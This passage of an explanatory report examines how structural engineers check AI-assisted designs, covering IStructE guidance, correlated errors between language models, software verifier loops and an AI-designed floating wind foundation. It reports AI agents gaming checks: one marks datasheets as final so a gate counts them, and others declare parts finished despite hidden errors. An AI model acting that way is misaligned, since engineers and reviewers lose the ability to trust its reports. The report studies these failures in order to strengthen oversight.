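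For both design and checking, the team leader and a principal of the organisation sign the certificates, and both must be competent in the field. In category 3, the designer proposes the outside checker, and the authority agrees to the choice based on experience and competence. If the designer and checker cannot settle a disagreement, they must notify the authority immediately.

Even in category 3, the design and checking teams work from the same approval in principle. If that document wrongly describes the deck as fixed to the beams, two separate companies can start from the same mistake. The checker has a duty to report anything in the document that needs to change, but may not notice the error.

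### What the companion note adds

Much of IStructE's companion note covers how to ask a language model good questions, for example by naming the country and the material. According to the note, engineers should get the method from the model but do the calculation themselves with the design code at hand, because language models sometimes produce equations that are not in the code.

A checking engineer should treat a language model's work as though a graduate had produced it. The checker should be familiar with the calculation process and check whether the designer followed it correctly. Whoever used the model remains responsible for the quality of the result.

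This is a reasonable starting point, but graduates and language models make somewhat different mistakes. A graduate may pick the wrong clause but will rarely invent one, so a checker who is used to graduates' work may not think to check that the clause exists. IStructE also warns that language models are overconfident and unlikely to ask for help, whereas a graduate who is unsure about the deck can ask.

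The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) strongly discourages using language models to check designs without human review. It says they "cannot currently be relied upon as independent checkers" because they lack the experience, judgement and contextual understanding to recognise subtle but serious errors. A designer may still use one to look for omissions and inconsistencies in their own reasoning. Once the designer issues the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility for its correctness.

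For categories 2 and 3, IStructE also requires the designer to record which language model they used and give that record to the checker. The checker should not use the same model, or any tool built on it. Many firms' in-house tools are "wrappers" around a commercial model, so two tools with different names and owners may use the same model. Running a tool on the firm's own computers does not make the check independent if the designer used the same model.

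IStructE presents the use of different programs as a consequence of the highways standard, but the standard's checking clauses call for separate models in every category, not different programs. IStructE's addition makes sense after the CROSS report of a program with wrong data for a steel section.

The addition does not apply to the footbridge, because that is in category 1. Its checker could ask the same language model the designer used whether the deck restrains the beams, get the same wrong answer, and still comply with the software rule. For small structures designed largely by AI, the approving authority could sensibly use its power to raise the category, or the client could ask for different software in the contract.

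### Two checks with a shared blind spot

Suppose that two checks each catch 70% of the errors in a design. If they are independent, the second check misses 30% of what the first one missed, so the share that gets past both is

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%.

Now suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to both checks, while each still catches 70% overall. Out of 100 errors, 80 are visible. Each check catches 70 of those 80 and misses the other 10, which is 12.5% of the visible errors. If the checks are independent on the visible errors, the share that gets past both is

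0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 0.2125, or about 21%.

More than twice as many errors get through, even though each check works as well as before. A firm that tested the checks separately would measure 70% for each in both situations, so it would not notice the problem.

A third check hardly helps if it has the same blind spot as the first two. It would reduce the 21% only to about 20%, whereas a third independent check would reduce the 9% to 2.7%. Even if the checkers caught every error outside the blind spot, 20% would still get through. Getting below 20% takes a checker who can see something the others cannot, for instance because they went to the site or started from the drawings.

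The 20% is an illustration, but such errors exist. No checker who starts from the AI's sheet can see the loose deck. Even the published standard can contain an error, as it did for the foundations of the Robin Rigg offshore wind farm.

Errors need not be completely invisible for this to matter. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the general case. If the two checks have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

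share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁)) √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

A correlation of 0 means knowing where one check failed doesn't help predict where the other failed. With equal miss rates, a correlation of 1 means the two checks fail in the same places. For two checks that each miss 30%, the formula reduces to 9% + 21% × ρ. The example with the blind spot has a correlation of about 0.58.

### Are models from different companies independent?

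Under IStructE's rule, a checker in category 2 or 3 may use a language model as long as it is not the one the designer used. Recent measurements suggest that even models from different companies are far from independent.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine companies on a mixture of mathematics and general exam questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder set of questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, judge whether claims were true. When they used a simple classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, they found correlations of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families.

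The table puts these correlations into the formula, again for two checks that each miss 30%.

| Measurement | Same company or family | Different companies or families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 20% missed by both | 19% missed by both |
| Chen, harder questions | 17% | 17% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 17% | 14% |

Full independence would give 9%, and switching to a model from a different company moves the figure only a small part of the way toward that. These results come from exam questions and short claims, and nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for structural calculations. But they give no reason to assume that software from a different company will make different mistakes.

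A second model's accuracy can matter more than whether it comes from a different company. Suppose the first check of a design misses 30% of errors, and the second can use a model from the same company that misses 20% or one from another company that misses 30%. With Chen's correlations for mixed questions, about 16% of the errors remain undetected after both checks with the same company's model, and about 19% with the other company's. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, going from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

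The situation is worse when one model designs and another checks, because the checker then matters only on the questions that the designer got wrong. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions overall. If their errors were independent, the checker would also be wrong on 10% of the designer's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.46, it would be wrong on

0.10 + 0.46 × 0.90 = 0.51,

or about half of them. A checker with an excellent score on a general test could therefore be a poor checker of that particular designer.

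If two models give different wrong answers, the engineer can see that something is wrong, and two wrong values for a bending moment would often differ. But models make the same error more often than chance would predict, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. For the footbridge, two models that both assume a fixed deck would both arrive at 0.73.

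Adding more models does not help much either. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

At that correlation, adding more models would not raise the figure above about 2.6, however many were added. The nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were all wrong on 29 of those.

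On the same measure, human annotators scored 5.8, which supports IStructE's preference for a human checker. The comparison somewhat favours people because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 annotators, so a misconception shared by most people would count as the correct answer.

Chen also found something similar to the blind spot in the worked example. In a larger test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail only about 2%. A group of problems that no model can solve would explain the difference, but so would mistakes in the answer key. If structural design has such a group of problems, measuring how often pairs of models agree will underestimate its size.

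Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by putting a claim and its opposite to both models separately. For the footbridge, these could be "the deck restrains the top flange" and "the deck does not restrain the top flange". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers could identify between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the written answers this way. In the rest, at least one model was consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A model that consistently but wrongly answers that the deck restrains the flange would pass the test, so this is an easy extra check but doesn't replace looking at the drawings.

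IStructE's software rule therefore seems too narrow on its own. It forbids the checker from using the designer's model but allows another model from the same company, and even a competitor's model may share many of the same errors. The requirement for a human checker is a stronger safeguard, provided that the checker decides what restrains the top flange before asking any model.

### How well founded the guidance is

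IStructE bases its view that language models cannot calculate reliably partly on an answer from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which the companion note reproduces. Asked whether people can trust language models with calculations, ChatGPT listed arithmetic mistakes in long calculations, invented formulas and mixed-up units as risks. IStructE states that it "verified and curated" the answer in June 2025.

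A chatbot's description of its own abilities is based on what people had already written about language models, mostly older ones, and not on a test of those abilities. IStructE could have tested several models by giving them a hundred beam calculations and counting the mistakes.

The same answer lists writing code and spreadsheet formulas as things language models do well. Having the model write these largely avoids the arithmetic problem, because a conventional program then does the multiplication. In the frame experiments by Geng and colleagues, the agents wrote input files and the analysis software calculated the forces. Such an agent can still choose the wrong support or load, but it will not miscalculate 15.6 × 8² / 8. The advice to have a person work through every number was cautious in mid-2025 and is now out of date for systems of this kind.

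IStructE's other guidance is already much less strict than the certificate, which involves both a technical manager and a checking engineer. *Implementing AI in structural engineering* includes tools that help to design structural elements among its examples of AI use. It acknowledges that such a tool may make an error, and suggests that a senior engineer review any designs it produces.

The ban on AI checkers could still be justified if language models calculated better, because it does not depend on arithmetic. A model with a perfect solver can still accept the assumption that the deck is fixed. But IStructE offers no measurements to support its claim about judgement and context. A good test would be to plant errors like the loose deck in real calculation packages, with the drawings attached, and compare how many chartered engineers and language models find. The word "currently" allows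 for a change of position, but IStructE has not specified what result would justify one.

Using a language model to add to the human check is also different from using it to replace the human checker. Suppose the human misses 30 errors out of 100, and a language model then finds only one in five of those. That would still reduce the missed errors to 24, at very little cost. This works only if the human checks as carefully as before, which is hard to guarantee once they know that a model will check the design afterwards.

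Many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design. IStructE asks whether a firm that uses AI to design meets that requirement, but doesn't answer. It also worries that firms will deskill their young engineers by giving AI the tasks that graduates used to do. It suggests keeping these tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. This would slow some firms down, but future chartered checkers will need to have learned to recognise errors such as a missing restraint.

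It also recommends that firms set up a way to report concerns about an AI tool, shut down unsafe tools and trace the projects that an error may have affected. A fault in a popular tool can affect hundreds of designs in the same month, far more than the few jobs affected by a graduate's misunderstanding.

### How other professional bodies approach it

Engineers Europe, which represents national engineering associations, issued its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* in July 2026. According to the note, engineers are personally responsible for approving work and cannot delegate that responsibility to tools. They should approve only what they understand well enough to justify.

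The controls depend on what the AI is used for. Tidying up text needs only a basic review. For technical summaries and preliminary analysis, a competent engineer should compare the output with known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements or formal sign-off needs formal verification and validation, traceable assumptions and an independent review.

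The footbridge calculation would be in the highest tier, although the bridge is only in check category 1. The tiers usefully complement the highways standard, which grades the structure regardless of how the designer worked. Engineers Europe also separates verification, which tests whether an output is correct, from validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. The AI's beam calculation would pass verification of its arithmetic but fail validation. Unlike IStructE, Engineers Europe does not specify whether a language model may carry out the independent review or whether the reviewer must use different software.

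The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), whose members design heating, ventilation and electrical systems, published a position statement in November 2026 (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*). CIBSE describes it as championing innovation while reinforcing professional accountability, human judgement and building safety. These principles are as general as those of Engineers Europe. IStructE's rules on who may check, and with which model, are much more specific.

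The surveyors' institution, RICS, has a professional standard on AI that took effect on 9 March 2026 and covers outputs with a material impact on the service, according to its *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*. A similar threshold for structural engineers would cover an assumed restraint but not a reworded paragraph in the report.

For all but minor structural works, Singapore's Building Control Act requires the developer or owner to appoint an accredited checker, an engineer registered for that role who has no professional or financial interest in the project. The checker reviews the structural design and does original calculations where necessary to judge the key structural elements. England's highways standard requires a checker from an outside organisation only in category 3, and the designer proposes that organisation. Singapore's rule makes the checker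 more independent of the designer, but two engineers with no business connection can still use the same language model. IStructE's software rule would therefore be useful in Singapore too.

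## An experiment on 44 structural designs: software checks before human review

IStructE wants a chartered or licensed engineer to check any design that a language model helped to produce. Much of that check is comparing numbers with limits, which a software verifier can do. A software verifier is a conventional program, such as a finite-element solver with design-code rules attached, that tests a design independently of the AI that made it. It contains no language model, so IStructE's objection to language models as independent checkers does not apply to it.

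In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (August 2026), Luo, Lin and colleagues at Fuzhou University in China measured what such a verifier adds. In their study, a language model designed small structures and had to repair every design that broke a rule.

### How the repair loop works

The user describes a structure in ordinary language, such as a truss with a span of 18 m. The system then works through these steps:

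1. The language model turns the request into dimensions, a material and loads. Its instructions are to ask about ambiguous wording and not to guess.
2. A program confirms that the computer model has nodes, a support and correctly applied loads. The system then draws the structure and waits for the user to confirm its type, dimensions, supports and loads.
3. A finite-element solver calculates the stresses and movements.
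4. A code checker compares these results with the limits and lists each violation, with the actual value, the limit and the size of the excess.
5. The language model receives the list, together with the direction in which to change the design, and proposes new dimensions.
6. The solver and the code checker test the new version. The loop ends when no violations remain, or after ten rounds.

In the paper's example of a repair instruction, the deflection exceeds the limit by 21%, and the model has to deepen the section or choose a higher grade of material. A higher grade would not help a steel beam, because stronger steel is no stiffer. The solver would report the same deflection in the next round and the model would have to try something else, so bad advice wastes a round but does not let a failing design pass.

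A design without violations then gets a score from 0 to 100 for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the total is below 70, or if safety or economy scores badly, the language model proposes three variants. The system analyses each and keeps the one with the best score.

All of this depends on the solver being correct. Luo and colleagues tested theirs on ten standard problems, comparing its results with textbook formulas for the simplest beams and mostly with separate models in the commercial program ANSYS for the rest. The results agreed to within 1% for the simplest beams and 2–3% for the other structures.

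### What the percentages count

The test set has 44 cases of five types. The researchers ran each case ten times with the loop and ten times without it, for 440 runs in each condition.

| Structure | Cases | Met the code without the loop | Met the code with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam (resting on a support at each end) | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever (fixed at one end only) | 8 | 100% | 100% |
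| Continuous beam (over several supports) | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

The version without the loop still had all five agents. The researchers also tried a single prompt to the language model and a single agent with all the tools, in 220 runs each. Both reached 56.8%, the same as the five agents without the loop, so adding agents did not improve the result until the verifier's findings went back to the model.

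The number of runs makes the 56.8% look better supported than it is. The researchers set the language model, DeepSeek V4, to give its most likely output every time, and repeated runs without the loop got identical scores. The figure represents 25 of 44 designs. It also depends on the mix of cases. The loop would have raised compliance from 0% to 96% if the set had contained only trusses and frames, and would have changed nothing if it had contained only simply supported beams and cantilevers.

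About six of the 440 runs with the loop still failed, all of them on frames. These frames had a poor layout from the start, which the loop could not fix because it can resize members but not rearrange them. In each case the system stopped after ten rounds, marked the design as failed and listed the remaining violations. Luo and colleagues say the system "fails loudly rather than quietly", which is what a reviewer needs.

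The loop's designs also used 5.8% less material on average but lost some of their spare strength, as the footbridge beam did when optimised. The mean of the lowest safety factors fell from about 10.4 to 6.7.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and ran nine cases five times each. The complete system's designs met the code in all 45 runs. Without the repair loop, only 32 runs (71.1%) met it. Without the scoring stage, every design still met the code, but the average score fell from 72.4 to 67.5. Removing the citations of code clauses made no measurable difference to compliance or the average score, although a reviewing engineer would want them.

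The paper's account of how much each of the two stages improved the designs is less reliable, because its description of the test set doesn't match its results. In the description, eight simply supported beams started out too weak and every continuous beam started out adequate, but in the results, all the simply supported beams passed without the loop and four continuous beams did not.

### Does the choice of language model matter?

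Luo and colleagues argue that compliance comes from the verifier rather than the language model. They replaced DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five cases, and all 15 runs met the code. This is weak evidence, because a system that fails 10% of the time would still pass 15 independent runs about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21). The researchers claim only that they found no detectable difference.

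A larger experiment partly supports them. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had four language models design whole buildings in a similar loop, in which only a physics program could accept a design. Between 77% and 91% of the designs passed in the loop, depending on the model, but only 58% to 62% passed a later earthquake simulation outside the loop. The experiment also tested ordinary coding agents, which decided for themselves when a design was finished. With the best such agent for each model, pass rates in the same simulation spanned 24 percentage points across the models.

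Without such help, older models were poor at structural analysis. When Geng and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write complete analysis scripts for their flat frames, it scored zero in all ten attempts on most problems, and it never succeeded in SAP2000 or ETABS. In one frame with bays of different heights, it drew a beam from the first column to the last, through a bay that did not reach that storey.

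Newer models do much better, though unevenly. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests from November on 17 finite-element programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 5 out of 5 on meshing a circle and on modelling steel that hardens as it yields. On the vibration of an elastic bar, GPT-6 Astra scored 5, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 3 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0. A firm therefore cannot assume that a model that does well on one kind of calculation will be safe to use on another.

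A correct calculation is also only part of the job. In *StructureClaw* (2026), a set of 150 structural-engineering scenarios, an agent passes only if every check on its work succeeds, and in some scenarios the right response is to ask a question instead of running the analysis. The main difficulties were keeping the description of the structure consistent during a conversation and rebuilding a model from images, both of which come before the solver starts.

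A stronger model than DeepSeek V4 would probably start above 56.8% and leave fewer errors for the loop to repair. A larger share of the remaining errors would then be ones the verifier does not test for.

### What the verifier leaves to a person

The Fuzhou code checker compares the largest deflection with a fraction of the span, which is 1/250 for a simply supported beam or a truss, 1/200 for a cantilever and 1/300 for a continuous beam or a frame. It also compares the largest stress with the strength of the material and, for trusses, limits the slenderness of members in compression, because long, thin members buckle at lower loads.

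Luo and colleagues describe no checks of connections, foundations, vibration or stability during construction, the stage at which the Yarra structure failed. All the models are two-dimensional and elastic, so they cannot represent buckling out of the plane.

The verifier would therefore accept the footbridge's 8 m beam if it sags by no more than 8,000 / 250 = 32 mm, since the bending moment uses 73% of the section's strength. It would do so whether or not the deck holds the top flange, because that affects neither the moment nor the sag.

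A better verifier would include a rule for lateral-torsional buckling, but the rule would still need the distance between sideways restraints as an input. If the language model enters the beam as fully restrained, the beam passes as before.

The confirmation step before the analysis is a sensible place to catch such a mistake, because a person who knows the site looks at the model before any results exist. But a side view of the beam with a support at each end is accurate whether or not the deck is loose, so a user could honestly confirm it. A prompt such as "What stops the top flange from moving sideways?" would be more likely to expose the mistake. The automatic check would miss it, because it only requires at least one fixed movement somewhere in the model.

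The experiment also did not test whether users notice a wrong drawing. The researchers scripted the user's replies to make the runs repeatable, so no human judgement went into the 98.6%.

A design based on a wrong brief passes the software checks just as easily. Suppose the client specifies a variable load of 3 kN/m for the footbridge when 5 kN/m is correct. The design load becomes 1.35 × 6 + 1.5 × 3 = 12.6 kN/m, the moment 100.8 kNm and the utilisation 0.59. The verifier passes the beam with a wide margin, and the scoring stage may even rate it as oversized and make it smaller.

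Language models can sometimes spot a bad brief, depending on how the engineer asks. In the October 2026 study *Calculation and rejection diverge* (short title), researchers gave models physically flawed problems about beams and disks.

The full paper, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 flawed problems when asked only whether each problem was feasible. When asked for a full answer, it accepted about half of the same flaws and calculated a result. An engineer can use this by asking, in a separate question, whether the brief is feasible before requesting a design. The footbridge would be a harder test, because a fixed deck is feasible but doesn't match the drawings.

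Another option is to stop the system at each decision that affects the rest of the work. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a structural member fails. A conventional solver produces all the numbers. The system stops when information is missing, and again for the user to confirm the type of method, choose among the advanced methods or request a more refined calculation. The user can change a choice before the solver has run, which is easier than finding a bad one in a finished report.

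### A bracket designed from a photograph

*From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) involves a person only at the end. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 received one photograph of a steel L-shaped bracket held against a wall. They had to infer the bracket's size, material, load and design code, analyse it and write a report. The run took 22 minutes and cost about $1. Wilke published the first run uncorrected and then measured the real bracket.

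The agents estimated the arms at 125 mm and the thickness at 2.5 mm, but the true values were 150 mm and 3.0 mm. They placed one hole 25 mm from the edge, twice the true distance of 12.5 mm. Four automatic reviews, called quality gates, covered the mesh, its accuracy, the agreement with hand calculations and compliance with the code, and none sent any work back. The agent that reviewed the mesh compared it with the same photograph, so it had no better source for the dimensions than the agent that estimated them had.

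The report concluded that the bracket was too weak for a 200 N shelf load, with a bending stress of 480 N/mm² in steel that yields at 200. That verdict survives the correct dimensions, partly by luck. The stress is proportional to the arm length divided by the square of the thickness, so the true value is

480 × (150 / 125) / (3.0 / 2.5)² = 400 N/mm².

The longer arm increases the stress, and the thicker steel reduces it. If the agents had overestimated the steel's thickness and underestimated the arm's length, both errors would have made the bracket look stronger than it was.

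How the screws hold the bracket mattered more. The agents tried three assumptions, from screws with some play to a back face clamped completely to the wall, and the highest calculated stress ranged from 799 to 2,024 N/mm². These peaks occur at the edge of the fixing, where the computer model exaggerates stress, so the agents did not use them for the code check. Unlike with the footbridge calculation, the reviewer could at least see from this report that the restraint was uncertain.

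Wilke requires a registered engineer to confirm the dimensions and material, judge the mesh, check the supports and loads, question the results and then personally certify the report. An autonomous system may not do the certification, however accurate it becomes, because the signature carries personal liability. Wilke also acknowledges that the gates are themselves language models, which raises the question of who verifies them. Measuring this bracket with a ruler would have revealed more than all four gates did.

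### Gates that direct the engineer's attention

Conventional programs can serve as the gates instead. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes an open-source platform on which AI agents design chemical plants. The engineering files refer to one another, and programs check them against 466 rules, such as one requiring every instrument on a diagram to be in the instrument list. Each finding gives the file and, where possible, the line where it occurs.

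A project stage has to pass its gates, but passing them does not count as approval. The platform distinguishes between proposed revisions, checked revisions, which have no serious findings, and approved revisions, which a responsible engineer has accepted. The software does not yet enforce these distinctions. In the trial, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 designed an ammonia plant, and other agents using the same model signed off the stages. The design work cost $224. No independent engineer had reviewed the design when Schweidtmann published it.

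Schweidtmann then planted faults in the files to see what the checks would find:

| Planted faults | Identified |
|---|---|
| Written by someone who knew the rules | 19 of 19 |
| Written by an agent that had not seen the rules | 4 of 12 |
| Implausible values that contradicted no rule | 0 of 4 |

The perfect score confirms that the rules work as intended. The result of four out of twelve is closer to what a user can expect, although twelve faults are too few for a precise rate. One fault was a safety valve set to open above the pressure its vessel was designed for, and the checks reported only that something had changed. They completely missed another fault, a valve altered to open if its control failed.

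In a further test, an agent had to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. It updated the flows and many of the documents but left the pipes and equipment at their old sizes, so 36 pipelines now exceeded their design velocity. The checks reported no errors because no rule compared a pipe's flow with its size. The agent disclosed this in its report, but an engineer who looked only at the error count would have missed it.

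Agents can also try to satisfy a gate without finishing the work it is meant to check. During the original design, one agent marked equipment datasheets as final so that a gate would count them, and a reviewing agent caught it. An engineer who relies on gates should therefore inspect some of the work behind a pass, especially where the agent can set the status that the gate reads.

### How much of the checking should move to software?

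There is a good case for moving most of the numerical checking to software. A program tests every member against every rule it contains, and repeats this after each revision. In the Fuzhou study, a complete design took about two minutes of computing and cost roughly 0.05 yuan, less than one US cent. An engineer could not recalculate a frame ten times for that amount. Engineers could spend the hours saved on checking the drawings, the site and the assumptions.

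Persuasive wording is also unlikely to make a solver give a wrong answer. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their physics program with a language model as judge, 58% of the designs it accepted broke the rules. With a stronger model, the figure was 57%. The judges saw the brief, the limits and the dimensions but no solver results. The experiment therefore shows that reading a design is a poor substitute for running the calculations, but not how well a language model would judge if it could run the analysis itself.

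Measurement helps even when the AI decides whether a design is finished. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had four language models design mechanical parts. In 14.1% of attempts, the model declared a part finished when it looked fine but had a wrong dimension or another hidden error. This fell to 3.2%, or 5 attempts out of 156, when the models had to see measurements of the final version before declaring it finished. When the same measurements were optional, it happened 14 times. A firm that gives its agents a checking tool should require them to use it on the version they submit.

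The main objection is that everyone then depends on what the verifier covers. With one of their language models, Jiang and colleagues found that 91% of designs passed the checks in the loop, but only 36% also passed the later earthquake and wind simulations and a rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. The loop didn't check that rule, and it had often met the strength limits by making columns thicker, which shortened the clear span between them.

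The researchers then added the rule to the loop. The share of designs that passed the loop fell from 91% to 62%, but 45% of all designs now passed every test. Among those that passed the loop, the share that also passed the later tests rose from 39% to 74%. A lower pass rate can therefore mean a better verifier. The later tests used the same physical model as the loop, so an error in that model would have affected both.

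The rules inside a verifier can be wrong too. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their own measuring program halfway through the study, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. They also asked an engineer to judge 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts. The engineer and the program disagreed on 14 parts, and ten of those disagreements came from a single bracket whose written description allowed a base either 40 mm or 48 mm deep. Only the client knows which depth they wanted, so even an exact measurement can't settle whether the bracket is correct.

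For unusual structures, such as floating wind turbine foundations, there may be few established rules to program. Schweidtmann adds that rules based on existing practice may reject a sound new idea, and that they can show an unconventional design is inconsistent but not that it is good. The reviewer has more to do on such a project and should rely less on a clean report from the verifier.

Moving the checking to software is therefore reasonable if somebody also checks the software. That person should compare the solver with another solver, list what the rules leave out, and test the verifier on designs containing faults devised by people who have not read the rules. If this takes an engineer 80 hours and the firm then uses the verifier on 500 designs, it adds less than ten minutes per design, far less than a manual recalculation would take. But a fault in the verifier that the engineer misses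 can affect all 500 designs, so the tracing that IStructE recommends for AI tools should also cover the verifier, including which version passed each design.

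## An AI-designed wind turbine foundation before a classification society

In the Fuzhou experiment, a program decided whether each design met the code. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, went further and sent an AI-made design to an outside reviewer. Their group at Zhejiang University built The AI Engineer, a system that designed a floating foundation for a 20 MW offshore wind turbine. The China Classification Society (CCS) asked three rounds of questions about the design and then granted it an "approval in principle".

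Where the sea is too deep for a foundation fixed to the seabed, the turbine stands on a floating hull held in place by mooring lines. The hull has to stay nearly upright while the wind pushes on the rotor, and its welds have to survive decades of waves.

### From a written brief to a hull

The language model in this system does not calculate anything. It chooses which program to run next and reads the result. If a run fails, it picks a correction from a predefined list, much as in the Fuzhou repair loop. The design goes through these steps:

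1. The language model turns the owner's requirements, the sea conditions and the society's rules into a structured specification.
2. Starting from a published reference platform, an optimiser removes material where the stress is low and puts it back where the stress is high, until a rough layout of the hull emerges.
3. The system enlarges this layout for the bigger turbine. It keeps the vertical dimensions and multiplies the horizontal ones by roughly the square root of the increase in power, so going from 5 MW to 20 MW would double them.
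4. A second optimiser chooses the diameters and wall thicknesses that give the lowest weight. No utilisation may exceed 1.0, and the platform may tilt by at most 5° on average and 10° at worst while the turbine is running. The natural frequency must stay clear of the frequencies at which the rotor turns and its blades pass the tower. With the required safety factor of 3, welds designed for 25 years need a calculated fatigue life of 75.
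5. A simulation program, Zwind, calculates how the turbine, hull and moorings respond together to normal and extreme conditions.
6. The system writes the drawings and a report, and a module called the Automated Reviewer scores the design out of 100.

Setting this up took about three person-months of specialist work. The system then produced several candidates that passed its own tests, and the team sent the one with the highest score, 91, to CCS.

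### What a classification society approves

Classification began with marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London, who formed a committee in 1760 to assess ships before insuring them. According to *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper by the societies' international association, IACS, a classification society publishes its own technical rules and checks ships against them during construction and throughout their working lives. It must not have interests in the companies that build, own or operate ships. CCS, founded in 1956, also reviews offshore structures such as floating wind platforms.

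For a new ship, the society reviews the plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard and the component makers, and attends the sea trials before it issues a certificate of class. The certificate attests only that the ship complies with the society's rules. IACS states that the certificate is not a warranty of safety and that the owner has overall responsibility for the vessel.

IACS also warns that the rules do not cover every part of a ship and cannot serve as a design code. That is a problem for a system like Zhejiang's, which turns the society's clauses into thresholds, because nothing in those thresholds requires an optimiser to leave spare strength in parts the rules do not cover.

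Approval in principle comes long before a certificate of class. The British road authority's document of the same name precedes the detailed calculations, whereas CCS reviews a concept already supported by calculations. Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle* says that such an approval confirms there are no conceptual issues, but does not guarantee later approval or assure that the design can meet any code. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2017) limits the approval to compliance with the "intent" of the most applicable rules, subject to conditions and a list of remaining work. Bureau Veritas has a separate "basic design assessment" for designs whose documents demonstrate compliance with the codes.

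The Zhejiang foundation is at the stage that a 17 MW floating foundation by the Chinese manufacturer Dongfang Electric had reached in 2024, and the Dongfang design's progress since then gives an idea of how much work remains. According to Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026), CCS approved that design in principle in September 2024. The designers then revised it several times, and CCS confirmed only in mid-2026 that the detailed design complied with its rules. That second review also covered the power cable, the mechanical and electrical equipment, fire protection and life-saving.

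### The documents and the three rounds of questions

The Zhejiang team followed the society's checklist. The table sorts the documents they submitted by the round of questions they bear on most closely.

| Round | What CCS asked about | Related documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design rationale, stability and basic static performance | Design basis, general arrangement and hull drawings, capacity plan, loading conditions, stability calculations |
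| 2 | Strength, fatigue life under combined loads, compliance with the codes | Global strength and rule calculations, structural drawings, classification of members, list of codes |
| 3 | Moorings, extreme conditions, layout of key components, load paths | Mooring calculations, layout and component drawings, motion analysis |

The stability calculations cover both the intact and the damaged platform, because a floating structure must stay upright after a collision floods part of it.

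The panel began by asking whether the design basis was justified, which is the right place to begin with AI-made work. A person looking at a drawing can ask the third round's question about load paths without repeating the calculations.

*海上浮式风电装备关键技术工程探索与实践* (2023), by Li, Yang and other engineers at CCS itself, lists six areas of analysis that a floating wind design needs: overall performance, global strength, moorings, fatigue, stability and the dynamic cable, which carries the power away and moves with the platform. The Zhejiang team's documents covered the first five but not the cable, so that analysis presumably belongs to the next stage.

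Yu and colleagues describe a panel that questioned the team about its calculations, but they do not mention CCS building a separate model. The checker of even a small footbridge on an English trunk road has to build one. Without a separate model, an error in Zwind would affect the design, the report and the team's answers, and the panel could find it only if a result looked wrong. Approval in principle is therefore a weaker check on the numbers than the footbridge gets, even though this one involved more people and a far larger structure.

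### Answering reviewers from the log

The system records every program it runs, every parameter it changes and every error that occurs. It also keeps the solvers' input files and gives each file a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the file. When the CCS panel questioned a figure, the team could trace it to the step that produced it. Yu and colleagues report that this made their replies substantially faster, but they give no times.

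The claim is plausible. If a reviewer doubts the peak tension in a mooring line, the team can look up the simulation, open its input file and read off the wave height and direction. In an ordinary office, the team might have to find the engineer who ran the analysis, who may not have kept the file. The log also records which correction the system made after each failure. The engineer in the NSPE opinion on utility repairs had much less information to work from.

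A log is less useful for working out what to ask. It shows which wave height the simulation used, but not whether that height is right for the site. For the footbridge, a log would show when the AI entered the beam as restrained, and the fingerprint would confirm that nobody had changed the entry since, but neither would show that the deck was loose. The log of a search through thousands of candidates is also far too long to read through, so it is useful only to a reviewer who already suspects something.

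### Is it better than the human design?

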